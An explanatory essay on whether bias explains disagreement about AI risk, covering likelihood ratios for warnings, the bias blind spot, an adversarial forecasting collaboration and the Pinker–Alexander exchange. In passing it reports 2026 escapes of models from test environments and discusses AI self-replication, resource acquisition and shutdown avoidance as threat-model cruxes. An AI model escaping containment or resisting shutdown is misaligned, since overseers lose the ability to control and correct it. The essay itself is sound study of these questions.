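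In C. S. Lewis's essay "Bulverism," Bulver's mother dismisses his father's correct claim about triangles by telling him he says it because he is a man. Lewis also describes a man who thinks he has a large balance at the bank. You may suspect wishful thinking, but you have to check his figures to know whether he is right. If they are correct, his wishes are irrelevant, and if they are wrong, his wishes may help explain the mistake. Likewise, saying that AI researchers fear superintelligence because they miss religion, or that their critics can't face death, doesn't show whether either side's argument is sound.

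Lewis's remedy works only for people who can check the argument themselves. In *The Genetic Fallacy*, Yudkowsky finds it strange to say that the causes of a belief never matter, since a belief is reliable only if a reliable process produced it. We trust a move suggested by the chess computer Deep Blue because we know how its program searches for moves, even though we couldn't evaluate the position as well ourselves. He still thinks technical arguments, where they exist, should come before speculation about motives. He advises people who discover that a source was bad to doubt everything they learned from it, without concluding that it was all false.

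The origin of a belief can even support it. Klement's *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* describes arguments that infer that a belief is probably true from the best explanation of why people hold it. If thirty engineers at a power station think a boiler is about to burst, the most likely explanation may be that they have noticed something wrong with it. But if they all heard the rumor from one nervous foreman, their agreement is much weaker evidence. People who cite the number of worried AI researchers are arguing in this way. A critic may therefore fairly ask where the worry came from, as long as she concludes only that the researchers' agreement is weaker evidence than it seemed.

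### What a warning is worth

Likelihood ratios work for testimony as well as for arguments, with the warning itself as the evidence. The table shows four imaginary people and how each one's warning should change a starting probability of 10%.

| Person | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it isn't | Likelihood ratio of a warning | 10% becomes, after a warning | 10% becomes, after no warning |
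|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A campaigner who warns regardless | 90% | 90% | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| A researcher who leans toward alarm | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 14% | 2.7% |
| An executive who would lose money by warning | 30% | 5% | 6 | 40% | 7.6% |
| Someone reliably wrong | 20% | 80% | 1/4 | 2.7% | 31% |

The campaigner's warning isn't evidence either way, so we should ignore it rather than count it against the danger. The researcher is biased too, but her warning is still weak evidence because she gives it more often when the danger is real. If she examined a new system and found nothing to worry about, that would be much stronger evidence and should reassure us a good deal, because she is so easily alarmed.

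The executive is heavily biased, since he would stay quiet 70% of the time even if the danger were real. His warning is strong evidence because a statement is more informative when it goes against the speaker's bias.

Believing the opposite of what someone says is justified only if that person is reliably wrong, and a motive to exaggerate doesn't make anyone reliably wrong. To treat a campaigner's warning as evidence of safety, you would have to show that he is more likely to warn when there is no danger than when there is.

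The same reasoning applies to reassurance. If the head of a company is 95% likely to call its products safe whether or not they are, then hearing him say so should not change our estimate of their safety.

Nobody knows these percentages for real people, but the table helps clarify disputes about whom to believe. People who call Amodei's warnings advertising are saying he would give them even if there were no danger, which would bring his ratio close to 1. People who point to the equity Coxon gave up are saying he probably wouldn't have resigned and warned the public unless he believed in the danger. Even if they are right about his sincerity, his ratio also depends on how good he is at recognizing danger.

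### One employee in a hundred

How a witness was selected also matters. Ballantyne (2015) points out in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* that a lawyer will look for experts who support her side. A sensible juror may therefore give an expert's opinion less weight even if the expert is unbiased.

Suppose a company has 100 employees, each of whom would independently warn the public with the same probabilities as the executive. If we choose one employee in advance and she warns us, the ratio is 6. But if a journalist asks all 100 and reports only that at least one is alarmed, we have learned almost nothing, because there is a 99.4% chance of at least one warning even if there is no danger. We would learn much more from the total number of warnings, since we would expect about 30 if the danger is real and about 5 if it isn't.

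Coxon's resignation is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if we had picked him in advance, because anyone at a large AI company could have made the news by doing the same. Marks's remark is less affected by this problem because it is about the senior staff in general, though he is also an employee whose word we have to take.

Counting warnings separately works only if people form their opinions independently. If a warning from a researcher who leans toward alarm has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, five independent warnings have a combined ratio of about 7.6, enough to raise an estimate from 10% to 46%. If four of the researchers are repeating what the fifth told them, the ratio is only 1.5 and the estimate should rise to 14%. Likewise, reassurances from five engineers who all learned their view from the same professor should count as one.

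### Four ways to call an opponent biased

Ballantyne mainly discusses disagreement between what philosophers call epistemic peers, people who are about equally well informed and equally able to judge a question. Learning that a peer disagrees with you is usually a reason to be less confident. You can stay as confident as you were if you have good reason to think that your peer is biased, so Ballantyne examines four ways of showing that someone is. By bias he means a tendency to err, so a biased person may still be right.

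One way to conclude that an opponent is biased is to argue from your own view. You assume you are right, so she must be wrong, and since she has the same evidence and ability as you and hasn't made a careless slip, she must be biased. Ballantyne rejects this argument, which would let anyone dismiss everybody who disagreed with them, including people who know far more.

Another way to justify discounting your opponent's view is to show that they have ignored evidence that should convince anyone. That works against members of the Flat Earth Society who know about the photographs from space. But the evidence on AI risk is much less decisive, and someone who has studied it can reasonably put the risk well above or below your estimate.

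You can also point to a source of bias. At a school music contest, you think Kirsten played much better than Aksel, but the man next to you thinks the opposite. Then you find out that he is Aksel's father. You can reasonably discount his opinion, unless he is also a professional contest judge trained to avoid favoring his own students. So when you find a source of bias, you also have to look properly for anything that might counteract it.

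A critic would need good reason to think that working for an AI company lowers people's estimates in order to discount LeCun's low estimate in this way. Amodei's much higher figure shows it doesn't always. It would also help to know whether LeCun held the same view before he joined Meta, because his salary there couldn't explain a view he already held.

The last way is to claim that you aren't biased, so if one of you is, it must be your opponent. The philosopher Richard Fumerton has made a similar argument. He wrote that he has more self-knowledge than many other academics he knows, though he admitted that he risked sounding like "a bit of a jerk".

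### The bias blind spot

Fumerton may be right about himself, but many people would say the same. People tend to see more bias in others than in themselves, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross first studied it in 2002. They had people read short descriptions of biases, then rate how prone to each one they and other people were, such as the average American or their fellow travelers at an airport. People rated themselves as less biased than others, and another team replicated the results in 2021.

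*Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) reports two larger experiments on 18 biases with 1,057 people from Canada and the United States. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much).

| | People | Average rating of others | Average rating of self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 653 | 4.73 | 4.20 |
| Experiment 2 | 404 | 4.84 | 4.36 |

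Respondents rated their own bias and that of the average respondent to the same survey, so the two average ratings should have matched if everyone had judged correctly. Instead, people rated themselves about half a point less biased than others. They still put themselves slightly above the middle of the scale, which means they admitted to a fair amount of bias.

In both experiments, people who did better on a test of cognitive ability had slightly larger blind spots, with a correlation of 0.20. When Mandel and colleagues tested people for six of the biases, differences in actual bias didn't explain this result, which suggests that the high scorers weren't simply right to think they were less biased than others.

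The usual explanation is that people look for bias in themselves by introspection, which rarely reveals it, but look for it in others by watching what they do. Pronin found that observers still saw more bias in other people than in themselves after hearing detailed reports of what those people had thought. But in Mandel's second experiment, how much people relied on introspection accounted for only about 1% of the differences in their blind spots.

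A simpler explanation did better. Before giving their ratings, participants read that people show each bias. This gave them reason to think the average respondent showed it, but little information about themselves. As this explanation predicts, 74% of people in the first experiment put others above the middle of the scale, while only 50% put themselves there. It also fits a 2002 finding that people rated one of their own parents as about as biased as themselves.

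Mandel and colleagues therefore doubt that the blind spot is mainly a failure of self-knowledge, and they think it may matter little outside the laboratory. *Humans' Bias Blind Spot and Its Societal Significance* presents it as a more serious problem, reporting that the effect begins in childhood, appears across cultures and affects people working in medicine, law and investing. Those findings make it less likely that one set of instructions produced the whole effect. But researchers who ask doctors about a bias may also begin by describing it as common, in which case their instructions could explain the result too.

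### The pilot and the oxygen detector

Ballantyne, writing before Mandel's experiments, relied on the blind spot to argue that we can seldom discount our opponents. He compares us to a pilot flying a small plane above 10,000 feet, where a lack of oxygen can impair her thinking without her noticing. The physiologist J. S. Haldane described a test in which two scientists in a low-pressure chamber turned blue and could hardly stand. One of them wrote an indignant note, "some bastard has turned tap", when onlookers let the air back in.

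Someone who suspects that he is biased about AI can't rule it out by rereading his own arguments and finding them convincing, because the bias may also affect how he judges them. He needs a check that the bias doesn't affect, just as a pilot who suspects that she is short of oxygen needs an oxygen detector rather than another look at her fuel calculation. Psychologists recommend arguing against your first opinion, but people who try hard to do this sometimes end up more certain that they were right.

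Ballantyne concludes that we should hold many disputed beliefs with less confidence. The 2022 results weaken his case somewhat, since the blind spot may be smaller than he assumed. But someone who claims to be the unbiased one still needs a reason other than the blind spot being small. Ballantyne also accepts that some cases are easy, such as Aksel's father or climate scientists paid by the oil industry. AI risk is harder because people on both sides have money, friends or a reputation at stake.

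### Each side must think the other biased

The philosopher Thomas Kelly thinks opponents will often accuse each other of bias even when they reason carefully. In his 2022 book *Bias: A Philosophical Study*, quoted in Public Discourse (2023), he defines bias as "a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness". A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high is biased in this sense.

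Suppose Ana and Ben have read the same papers on AI, and Ana thinks the evidence supports a 30% risk while Ben thinks it supports 1%. If they keep giving figures like these, Ana will think Ben's are consistently too low, and he will think hers are consistently too high. In *Bias, norms, introspection, and the bias blind spot*, Kelly uses this account to explain why people who are told they are biased so often reply that their accuser is. He also argues that introspection could never be a reliable way to find one's own biases, and that "even God" couldn't have made us able to do it. Similarly, you can't tell that a scale reads too high by studying the number it shows, only by weighing something whose weight you already know.

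Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Bias* objects that Kelly's definition of bias is too broad. A basketball referee who always makes the same wrong call, equally often against both teams, systematically departs from the rules but isn't biased. This matters for AI because calling someone biased usually suggests favoritism. Someone who always underestimates exponential growth may have no preference about AI, and showing him the calculation would help more than questioning his motives.

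Kelly also argues that a person who really is unbiased is generally in a stronger position to keep her view when others disagree. The same review replies with the story of Truenorth, who was born with a reliable sense of direction but doesn't know it. Friends blindfold him and spin him around, and he correctly points north ten times in a row. Nobody tells him the results, so despite his reliability he has no more reason to be confident than someone who is guessing. Matheson's *Disagreement, Skepticism, and Begging the Question* (2024) also rejects Kelly's claim that unbiased people can conclude from their own lack of bias that their opponents are biased. Kelly defends his view in *Bias Defended* (2024).

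Whoever is right, Kelly's claim doesn't help Ana and Ben much. Each thinks they are the unbiased one, so each would use it as a reason not to change their mind. Machuca (2024) favors suspending judgment in several philosophical disputes, because in real life we know too little about ourselves or our opponents to justify favoring our own side. Ana and Ben could suspend judgment about free will. But if they have to vote on a law about AI, they will act on some estimate of the risk even if they decline to state one.

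Bernáth and Tőzsér (2021), in *The biased nature of philosophical beliefs in the light of peer disagreement*, present a gloomier argument. If the leading experts in philosophy have the same evidence and are equally able, something else must explain why they never agree, such as what they want to be true. Both sides are therefore biased, and so is everyone who joins in. Bernáth and Tőzsér can't find a false premise, but they don't accept the conclusion, partly because experts will never agree on that either.

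The argument applies less well to AI because the experts don't all have the same evidence. Employees of AI companies have seen systems that outsiders haven't, while economists and historians know things that most engineers don't. Those differences could explain some of the disagreement even if none of them were biased.

### Ammunition

Knowing about biases can make people argue less honestly. In *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*, Yudkowsky recalls telling his mother that when experts say they are 99% sure, they are right only about 70% of the time. He quickly added that she should apply this evenly, including to herself, but she replied that it was great and that she was going to use it all the time.

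Yudkowsky also tells of a man who learned that clever people are good at defending false beliefs. The next time Yudkowsky said something the man disliked, the man accused him of being too clever, without pointing to any flaw in what he said. Yudkowsky calls this a "Fully General Counterargument", a reply that works equally well against true and false claims. "You only think that because you're afraid of death" is another, since someone can say it to either side of the AI debate.

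For evidence, Yudkowsky cites a study by the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge. They found that people spend more effort attacking arguments they dislike than arguments they like, and that politically knowledgeable people do this more. Later researchers had mixed results when they tried to replicate Kahan's similar finding about people who are good with numbers, so knowledge may not always make the problem worse.

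Scott Alexander argues more broadly in *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, that anyone can find a bias to explain any opinion. He could be called biased toward conservatism as a well-off straight white man, or toward liberalism as an atheist Jewish psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area. People also notice mainly the biases that work against them. In one experiment, supporters of Israel and supporters of the Palestinians watched the same video about the conflict, which was meant to be neutral, and each group thought it favored the other side.

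Alexander adds that people accused of bias can do little in response. When someone suggests to him that his upbringing produced one of his opinions, he examines the opinion, and it still seems right. He has probably known about his upbringing for years and already allowed for it.

He is also unsure how to treat people with a personal stake, who have more reason to be biased but may also know more. If King Edward and a Jew had debated whether to expel the Jews from England, it would have been absurd to trust the king more because he had less to lose. Similarly, the people who know the most about the newest AI systems often own shares in the companies that build them. Someone who wants to dismiss Hubinger can call him biased because he works for an AI company, then cite a calmer engineer from the same company as well informed because she works there.

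### When the argument is too hard to check

Despite these dangers, most people can't avoid judging sources. A nurse with one free evening can't work out whether training will produce systems that resist shutdown. Ballantyne himself says we can't believe everything we hear or check every claim, so we need a quick way to decide what to set aside. If the nurse ignored bias altogether, she would have to give a company's advertisement as much weight as an outside laboratory's test of the same product.

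Alexander accepts several uses of bias arguments. One is to tell people something they didn't know, such as that a drug's manufacturer paid for the study showing that the drug works. Another is to give a number, such as the share of researchers in a field who belong to one political party. By this standard, it helps the nurse to learn who funded a survey of AI researchers, but not to hear that society is full of hostility to technology.

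He also thinks it's fair to discount a source when a less biased one is available. On the results of a particular safety test, the nurse could prefer an evaluator that the company doesn't pay. But on the overall risk of extinction, she may find that the people with no stake in the answer have also spent the least time on the question.

One of Alexander's readers suggested making accusations of bias more useful by naming a fact the other person may have missed and saying where to find it. Instead of telling an engineer "You work for an AI company", which gives her nothing to think about, a critic could say "You may not have seen this test, because your company didn't publish it." She could then read the test and check it without having to trust the critic.

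Alexander thinks the most valuable biases to look for are one's own, since people are less likely to invent those. He suspects he is biased against communism because many of the communists he met were nasty to him, so he reads communist books and looks for the best communist arguments. Someone who suspects he dismisses AI risk because the people who worry about it annoy him could read the strongest case for it, and someone whose friends are all frightened could read the strongest case against it.

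## How much of the disagreement about AI risk comes from bias?

In the spring of 2023, 22 people who disagreed about AI risk spent eight weeks studying each other's views, and the two sides ended almost as far apart as they began. Bias could explain that, but so could several more legitimate reasons for disagreement. In this collaboration and two other studies, researchers looked for the points on which the two sides differ.

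### Eight weeks with the other side

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and say in advance what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the project as a follow-up to its 2022 tournament.

The 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament and had given good reasons. The 11 concerned participants were researchers who worked on AI safety or knew about AI, and the organizers expected them to put the chance of a catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in the effective altruism movement recommended them. The organizers chose participants for their disagreement, so the gap between the groups doesn't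 show how divided experts are in general.

Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A world where AI ruled over billions of people would not count.

| | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
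| Median estimate at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Median hours spent | 80 | 31 |

Even at the end, the most worried skeptic gave a lower estimate than the least worried member of the concerned group. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. But three of the six did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously, not because of the skeptics' arguments.

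Researchers in other fields also tend to keep their views after working with an opponent. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had tried adversarial collaboration said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said neither had, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

### Did they misunderstand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap. The groups might not understand each other's arguments, might expect different things to happen by 2030, might expect different things in the longer run, or might disagree about matters beyond AI.

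Misunderstanding explains little of the disagreement. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study held one-on-one video calls every two weeks, and at the end each side listed the other's best arguments much as the other side had listed them. A reader of the institute's summary noticed one exception, which was that the skeptics left out the concerned group's first argument, that humanity's survival requires many things to go right. Someone can also list an argument without appreciating its strength, but these participants understood each other far better than most people who argue about AI.

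### What they expected by 2030

To test the second explanation, participants looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates. The best one for bringing the sides together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the outside world. Rosenberg and colleagues show its effect with two participants they call Blake and Yael.

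| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate at the time | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Both thought METR probably wouldn't find the abilities, so they could expect the answer to narrow the gap by about one point on average, or 5%. Nearly all of that would come from Yael worrying less if METR didn't find them.

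The 2026 escapes from test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic make a "yes" look more likely than it did in 2023, but they don't settle the question, because a model could escape from a test without being able to copy itself, support itself and resist shutdown. A "yes" would widen the gap between Blake and Yael in percentage points, though the median skeptic expected to respond more strongly than Blake, going from 0.1% to 1%.

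Someone who is nearly sure of an answer must also be nearly sure that no evidence will change it much, which limits how much any crux could be expected to change her estimate. For example, a skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't think there is more than a 10% chance of learning something that would raise her estimate to 1%, because a 10% chance of ending up at 1% already accounts for her whole 0.1%.

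The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates by 2030, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, while the median skeptic's wouldn't change. The skeptics would respond most to a change among superforecasters. This could reflect group loyalty, but it may also be reasonable, because if people whose judgment you trust change their minds, they have probably seen something important. Rosenberg and colleagues think the second explanation is likelier, though they didn't test it.

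### A difference of four centuries

The groups agreed about more than their headline figures suggest. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant an 88% chance, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450, with three skeptics answering "never".

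The skeptics expected that some important tasks would still need people and that capable robots would take much longer to develop than capable software. They also saw about a 20% chance that people would build powerful AI by 2100 and then not deploy it widely, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

The organizers also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe drop in human well-being.

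| When one of these outcomes happens | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't add up exactly. Over a thousand years the two groups are fairly close, and much of their disagreement is about timing. But they are also closer partly because the definition is broader. For AI deliberately causing human extinction by 2100, the medians were 0.02% and 12%, a 600-fold difference.

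80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlighted the long-run figures because they show even some skeptics see a real chance of catastrophe. One skeptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". People who spend 80 hours on a question haven't dismissed it, so we can learn little from the project about the biases of people who do dismiss AI risk.

### Different ideas of what is normal

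The fourth explanation also had some support. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as humans did on most continents. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but the skeptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone, while the concerned group thought it was that humans would survive alongside something much smarter.

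Skeptics argued that extinction was unlikely because it would require many steps, while concerned participants argued the same about survival. Both lines of reasoning can produce the errors with multi-step arguments described earlier. Skeptics also generally gave little weight to untested theories about AI and wanted to see dangerous behavior first.

These findings come from only 22 people, and some of their answers were unstable. The organizers twice asked what participants would think if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. Concerned participants' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe in that case was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question, but 17% when they spent about an hour, lower than the 25% they had started with. Concerned participants also predicted that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates,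 but several then lowered them because of policy news.

### What podcast guests disagree about

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the sources of disagreement in existing interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, which has hosted many AI researchers and executives. The interviews dated from April 2018 to March 2026. The researchers had language models break each guest's case into a conclusion and its premises, including unstated ones, and sort the premises into facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, value judgments and definitions.

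This gave 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The models then compared optimists with pessimists in 9,182 pairings. In the 82% of pairings where the conclusions contradicted each other, the models looked for the premises where the two arguments first split.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of basic disagreements |
|---|---|---|
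| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Definitions make up the rest. Guests disagreed far more about forecasts and causes, and far less about present facts, than they would have if disagreement were spread evenly, which is why the two columns don't match. LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they differ on whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and on whether many well-behaved AI systems could make a serious failure recoverable.

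Koçak and colleagues studied the reasons people state, and they make no claim about why people give them. An executive who wants to believe his product is safe will forecast slow progress, or say that engineers can correct a system's mistakes as they appear, rather than say he doesn't mind extinction. A campaigner who wants the danger to be real will forecast the opposite. Motivated reasoning would therefore produce disagreement about forecasts and causes, just as honest reasoning does. It may even be more likely to involve forecasts and causes, because nobody can yet check a claim about 2050.

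There are also other reasons for caution. One host chose all the guests, and most of the pairings are between people who never spoke to each other and might have resolved some differences if they had. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they didn't check the later step of comparing one argument with another.

### Tools and agents

Some disagreement might come from ignorance of the arguments. Severin Field investigated this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academics. He emailed 1,090 people, and about one in ten replied.

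Field asked experts how far they agreed with nine statements and found that the answers tended to form two clusters. One cluster, which describes AI as a controllable tool, includes the beliefs that future systems won't have goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. The other, which describes AI as an uncontrollable agent, includes the beliefs that advanced systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves and that researchers should worry about catastrophe. This shows which beliefs tend to go together, but not that experts form two separate camps. On several of the statements, the average answer was close to the middle of the scale.

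Many of these experts didn't know basic ideas from AI safety. Field asked about instrumental convergence, the idea that a system will try to stay switched on and gather resources whatever its final goal. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. He also asked about scalable oversight, methods for supervising AI systems that become more capable than people. Among those who knew it well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

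Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. That is possible, but worry could also lead people to read about safety. About ten respondents were safety researchers, who knew the safety terms and were much more worried than the others, so they may account for a good part of the difference. The link was also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers.

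Field also ran a small experiment that avoids the problem of which came first. He randomly assigned participants one of four passages to read, including a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions moved slightly toward concern, but too little to show that the reading had any effect. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

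The 2023 collaboration is stronger evidence against ignorance as a general explanation for the disagreement, because its skeptics learned the arguments thoroughly and kept their estimates of the risk at about 0.1%. Ignorance may still explain the views of many researchers who have never looked into the subject.

### Why careful people might not converge

Two well-informed people can still disagree after weeks of discussion without either being biased. The economist Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people can't disagree about a probability if they started from the same probabilities and if their current beliefs and their rationality are common knowledge between them. But *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, which explains the theorem, calls the assumption of identical starting points problematic, and the participants in the 2023 project clearly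 didn't share one.

People who start from different assumptions can keep disagreeing even if they all treat new evidence correctly. To go from 0.12% to 20%, a skeptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely to appear if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Eight weeks of conversation and background reading will rarely provide that. This explanation fits the project well, but it doesn't rule out bias, because people can choose their starting assumptions for bad reasons. For example, whether someone thinks first of the inventions humanity has survived or of the mammals that have gone extinct may depend on whether they find AI exciting or frightening.

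People may also differ in how far they trust long arguments. Suppose that the case for AI risk, if correct, implies an 80% chance of catastrophe, and that there are no other routes to catastrophe. Someone who thinks one such argument in four is correct will estimate the risk at 20%, and someone who thinks one in fifty is correct will estimate it at 1.6%. To reach the skeptics' 0.12%, a person would have to think that only about one in 670 is correct. That is a very harsh view of long arguments, so the skeptics probably needed their other reasons too, such as the difficulty of killing everybody.

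Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued about whether this difference in trust was itself a bias. One suggested that people who predict a break with the past have to give long arguments, whereas their opponents can just point to the past. On this view, the concerned group relies on theory because its position requires it, not because its members prefer it. Another reader replied that this was probably right but didn't make the concerned side more credible, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong. This reader also thought the concerned side had more reason to fool itself, since its members would be among the most important people in history if they were right, while the superforecasters would lose little by moving their estimates to 2% or 3%. That is plausible, though forecasters known for calm judgment also have a reputation to protect.

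The question may be too hard for anyone to answer well. Most research on forecasting skill covers events up to two years ahead, and nobody has shown that people can forecast technology in 2100. When evidence is thin and forecasters can't learn from outcomes whether they were right, careful people can reach very different estimates. Many participants on both sides said they had little confidence in their own estimates.

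So none of the three studies can show what share of the disagreement comes from bias. The collaboration makes misunderstanding an unlikely cause among people who have studied the subject, and the podcast study suggests that differences in values are a minor one. Bias, different starting assumptions, different levels of trust in long arguments, and honest uncertainty all remain possible causes, because any of them would leave people still disagreeing after eight weeks of discussion.

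### A study that could tell them apart

Researchers could separate these explanations by having people commit to how they would interpret evidence before they see it. They would recruit experts at random, ask each for their p(doom), and describe several safety tests whose results the experts didn't yet know. For each possible result, the experts would give a likelihood ratio, which determines how much that result should change their estimates.

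Suppose an engineer puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%. She says one alarming result would be twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, and one reassuring result would be half as likely. By her own figures, the alarming result should raise her estimate to 33%, and the reassuring one should lower it to 11%. If she goes to 33% after the alarming result but only to 18% after the reassuring one, she is giving the reassuring result too little weight. A skeptic might instead give too little weight to the alarming one.

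The researchers would also ask all participants to judge long arguments about other subjects, taken from old forecasts whose outcomes are known, with names and dates disguised. If the concerned participants trusted long arguments only when the subject was AI, that would suggest special pleading. So would skeptics rejecting long arguments for danger but accepting equally long ones for safety. A month later, all participants would estimate the risk again without having seen anything new.

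| Main cause of the disagreement | What the researchers should see |
|---|---|
| Bias | People move less than their own figures require, mainly when a result is unwelcome |
| Different starting assumptions | People move as much as their figures require in both directions, and stay apart |
| Different trust in long arguments | The two sides differ in the same way on subjects unrelated to AI |
| Honest uncertainty | Estimates change a good deal after a month, in no consistent direction |

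Several of these could be true at once, and the sizes of the effects would show which mattered most. Measuring each person's fear of death, financial interests and friends' opinions at the start would also show whether any of the three predicted the lopsided changes.

The design would miss a bias that had already shaped someone's starting assumptions. To detect it, researchers would have to follow students for years, beginning before they had a firm view, and see whether their estimates changed after they joined an AI company or a safety group. A new job brings new information as well as a salary and new friends, so the most useful questions would be ones on which employees have no more information than outsiders.

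## How can a reader weigh a real argument about AI risk fairly?

Someone reading a magazine article about AI can't run a study like that, but she can examine the article's argument. She can write down its claim, including the outcome and the date, and cross out every sentence about the other side's psychology. Then she can suppose the best objection to the remaining reasons succeeds, and ask what would still be true. Many arguments she could practice on appeared in the months after Coxon's resignation.

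### Pinker and Alexander

On 20 September 2026, Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, challenged Steven Pinker to a public debate on AI. Pinker declined. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) calls such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He stands by his view that most doom scenarios are preposterous, starting with one in which an AI that makes paperclips uses our bodies as raw material. He adds that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person.

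Alexander thinks Pinker has done both. He accuses Pinker of saying, or helping others to say, that people fear AI because they are male and that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy. Pinker says the accusation puzzles him. But his passage in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) mixes criticism of the argument with criticism of the people making it. He doubts the case for AI risk because he sees it as a chain of abstract reasoning with "one dubious assumption after another". He also says the people making it share this bad habit with parts of the rationalist and effective altruism communities. The first criticism doesn't depend on the second, since dubious assumptions weaken an argument whoever makes it. But to judge the first criticism, a reader would have to know which assumptions are dubious.

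If Alexander's accusation is true, it shows that Pinker was unfair, but it doesn't change how dangerous AI is. Alexander had made fun of psychological explanations years earlier, in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He pretended to explain away black holes by saying that superstar physicists take all the university money from the humanities, so they imagine stars that suck in everything around them.

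The more useful part of the exchange is about intelligence. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, quotes Pinker's argument that people worried about AI treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals to humans to AI and ends in "perfect omniscience". Pinker thinks an intelligent system is a mechanism good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

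Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be even more intelligent, and that at some point these models will surpass humans. He expects progress to level off eventually but sees no good reason why it would do so just below human level. He adds that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and that researchers have found similar patterns in rats and primates. He also says that the AI models that translate best write the best sonnets.

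He then lists forecasts that Pinker got wrong. In 2022, GPT-3 couldn't work out how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and added another. Pinker guessed that larger models would keep failing at such problems, but GPT-4 could solve this one. An OpenAI model has since solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids.

Pinker's wrong forecasts are evidence against his theory as well as his reliability as a forecaster, because he based them on the theory. If intelligence were just a collection of separate skills, we wouldn't expect new models to improve at so many of them together. But the wrong forecasts don't weaken his point about experiments. A machine that knew more than every virologist might still have to grow a virus in a laboratory, which takes time and gives people a chance to notice.

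If Alexander is completely right about intelligence, machines will surpass us, but a reader still needs a reason to think they would harm us. If Pinker is right instead, AI will remain uneven, but a system that is excellent at designing viruses and terrible at poetry could still be very dangerous.

Pinker published a much longer essay in November, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). It begins with the ending of *AI 2027* in which AI kills nearly everyone. He reports that Alexander has put the chance of extinction from AI between one in five and one in three, without giving dates. He points out that *AI 2027* gave 2027, then about six weeks away, as the most likely year, though the median dates were later.

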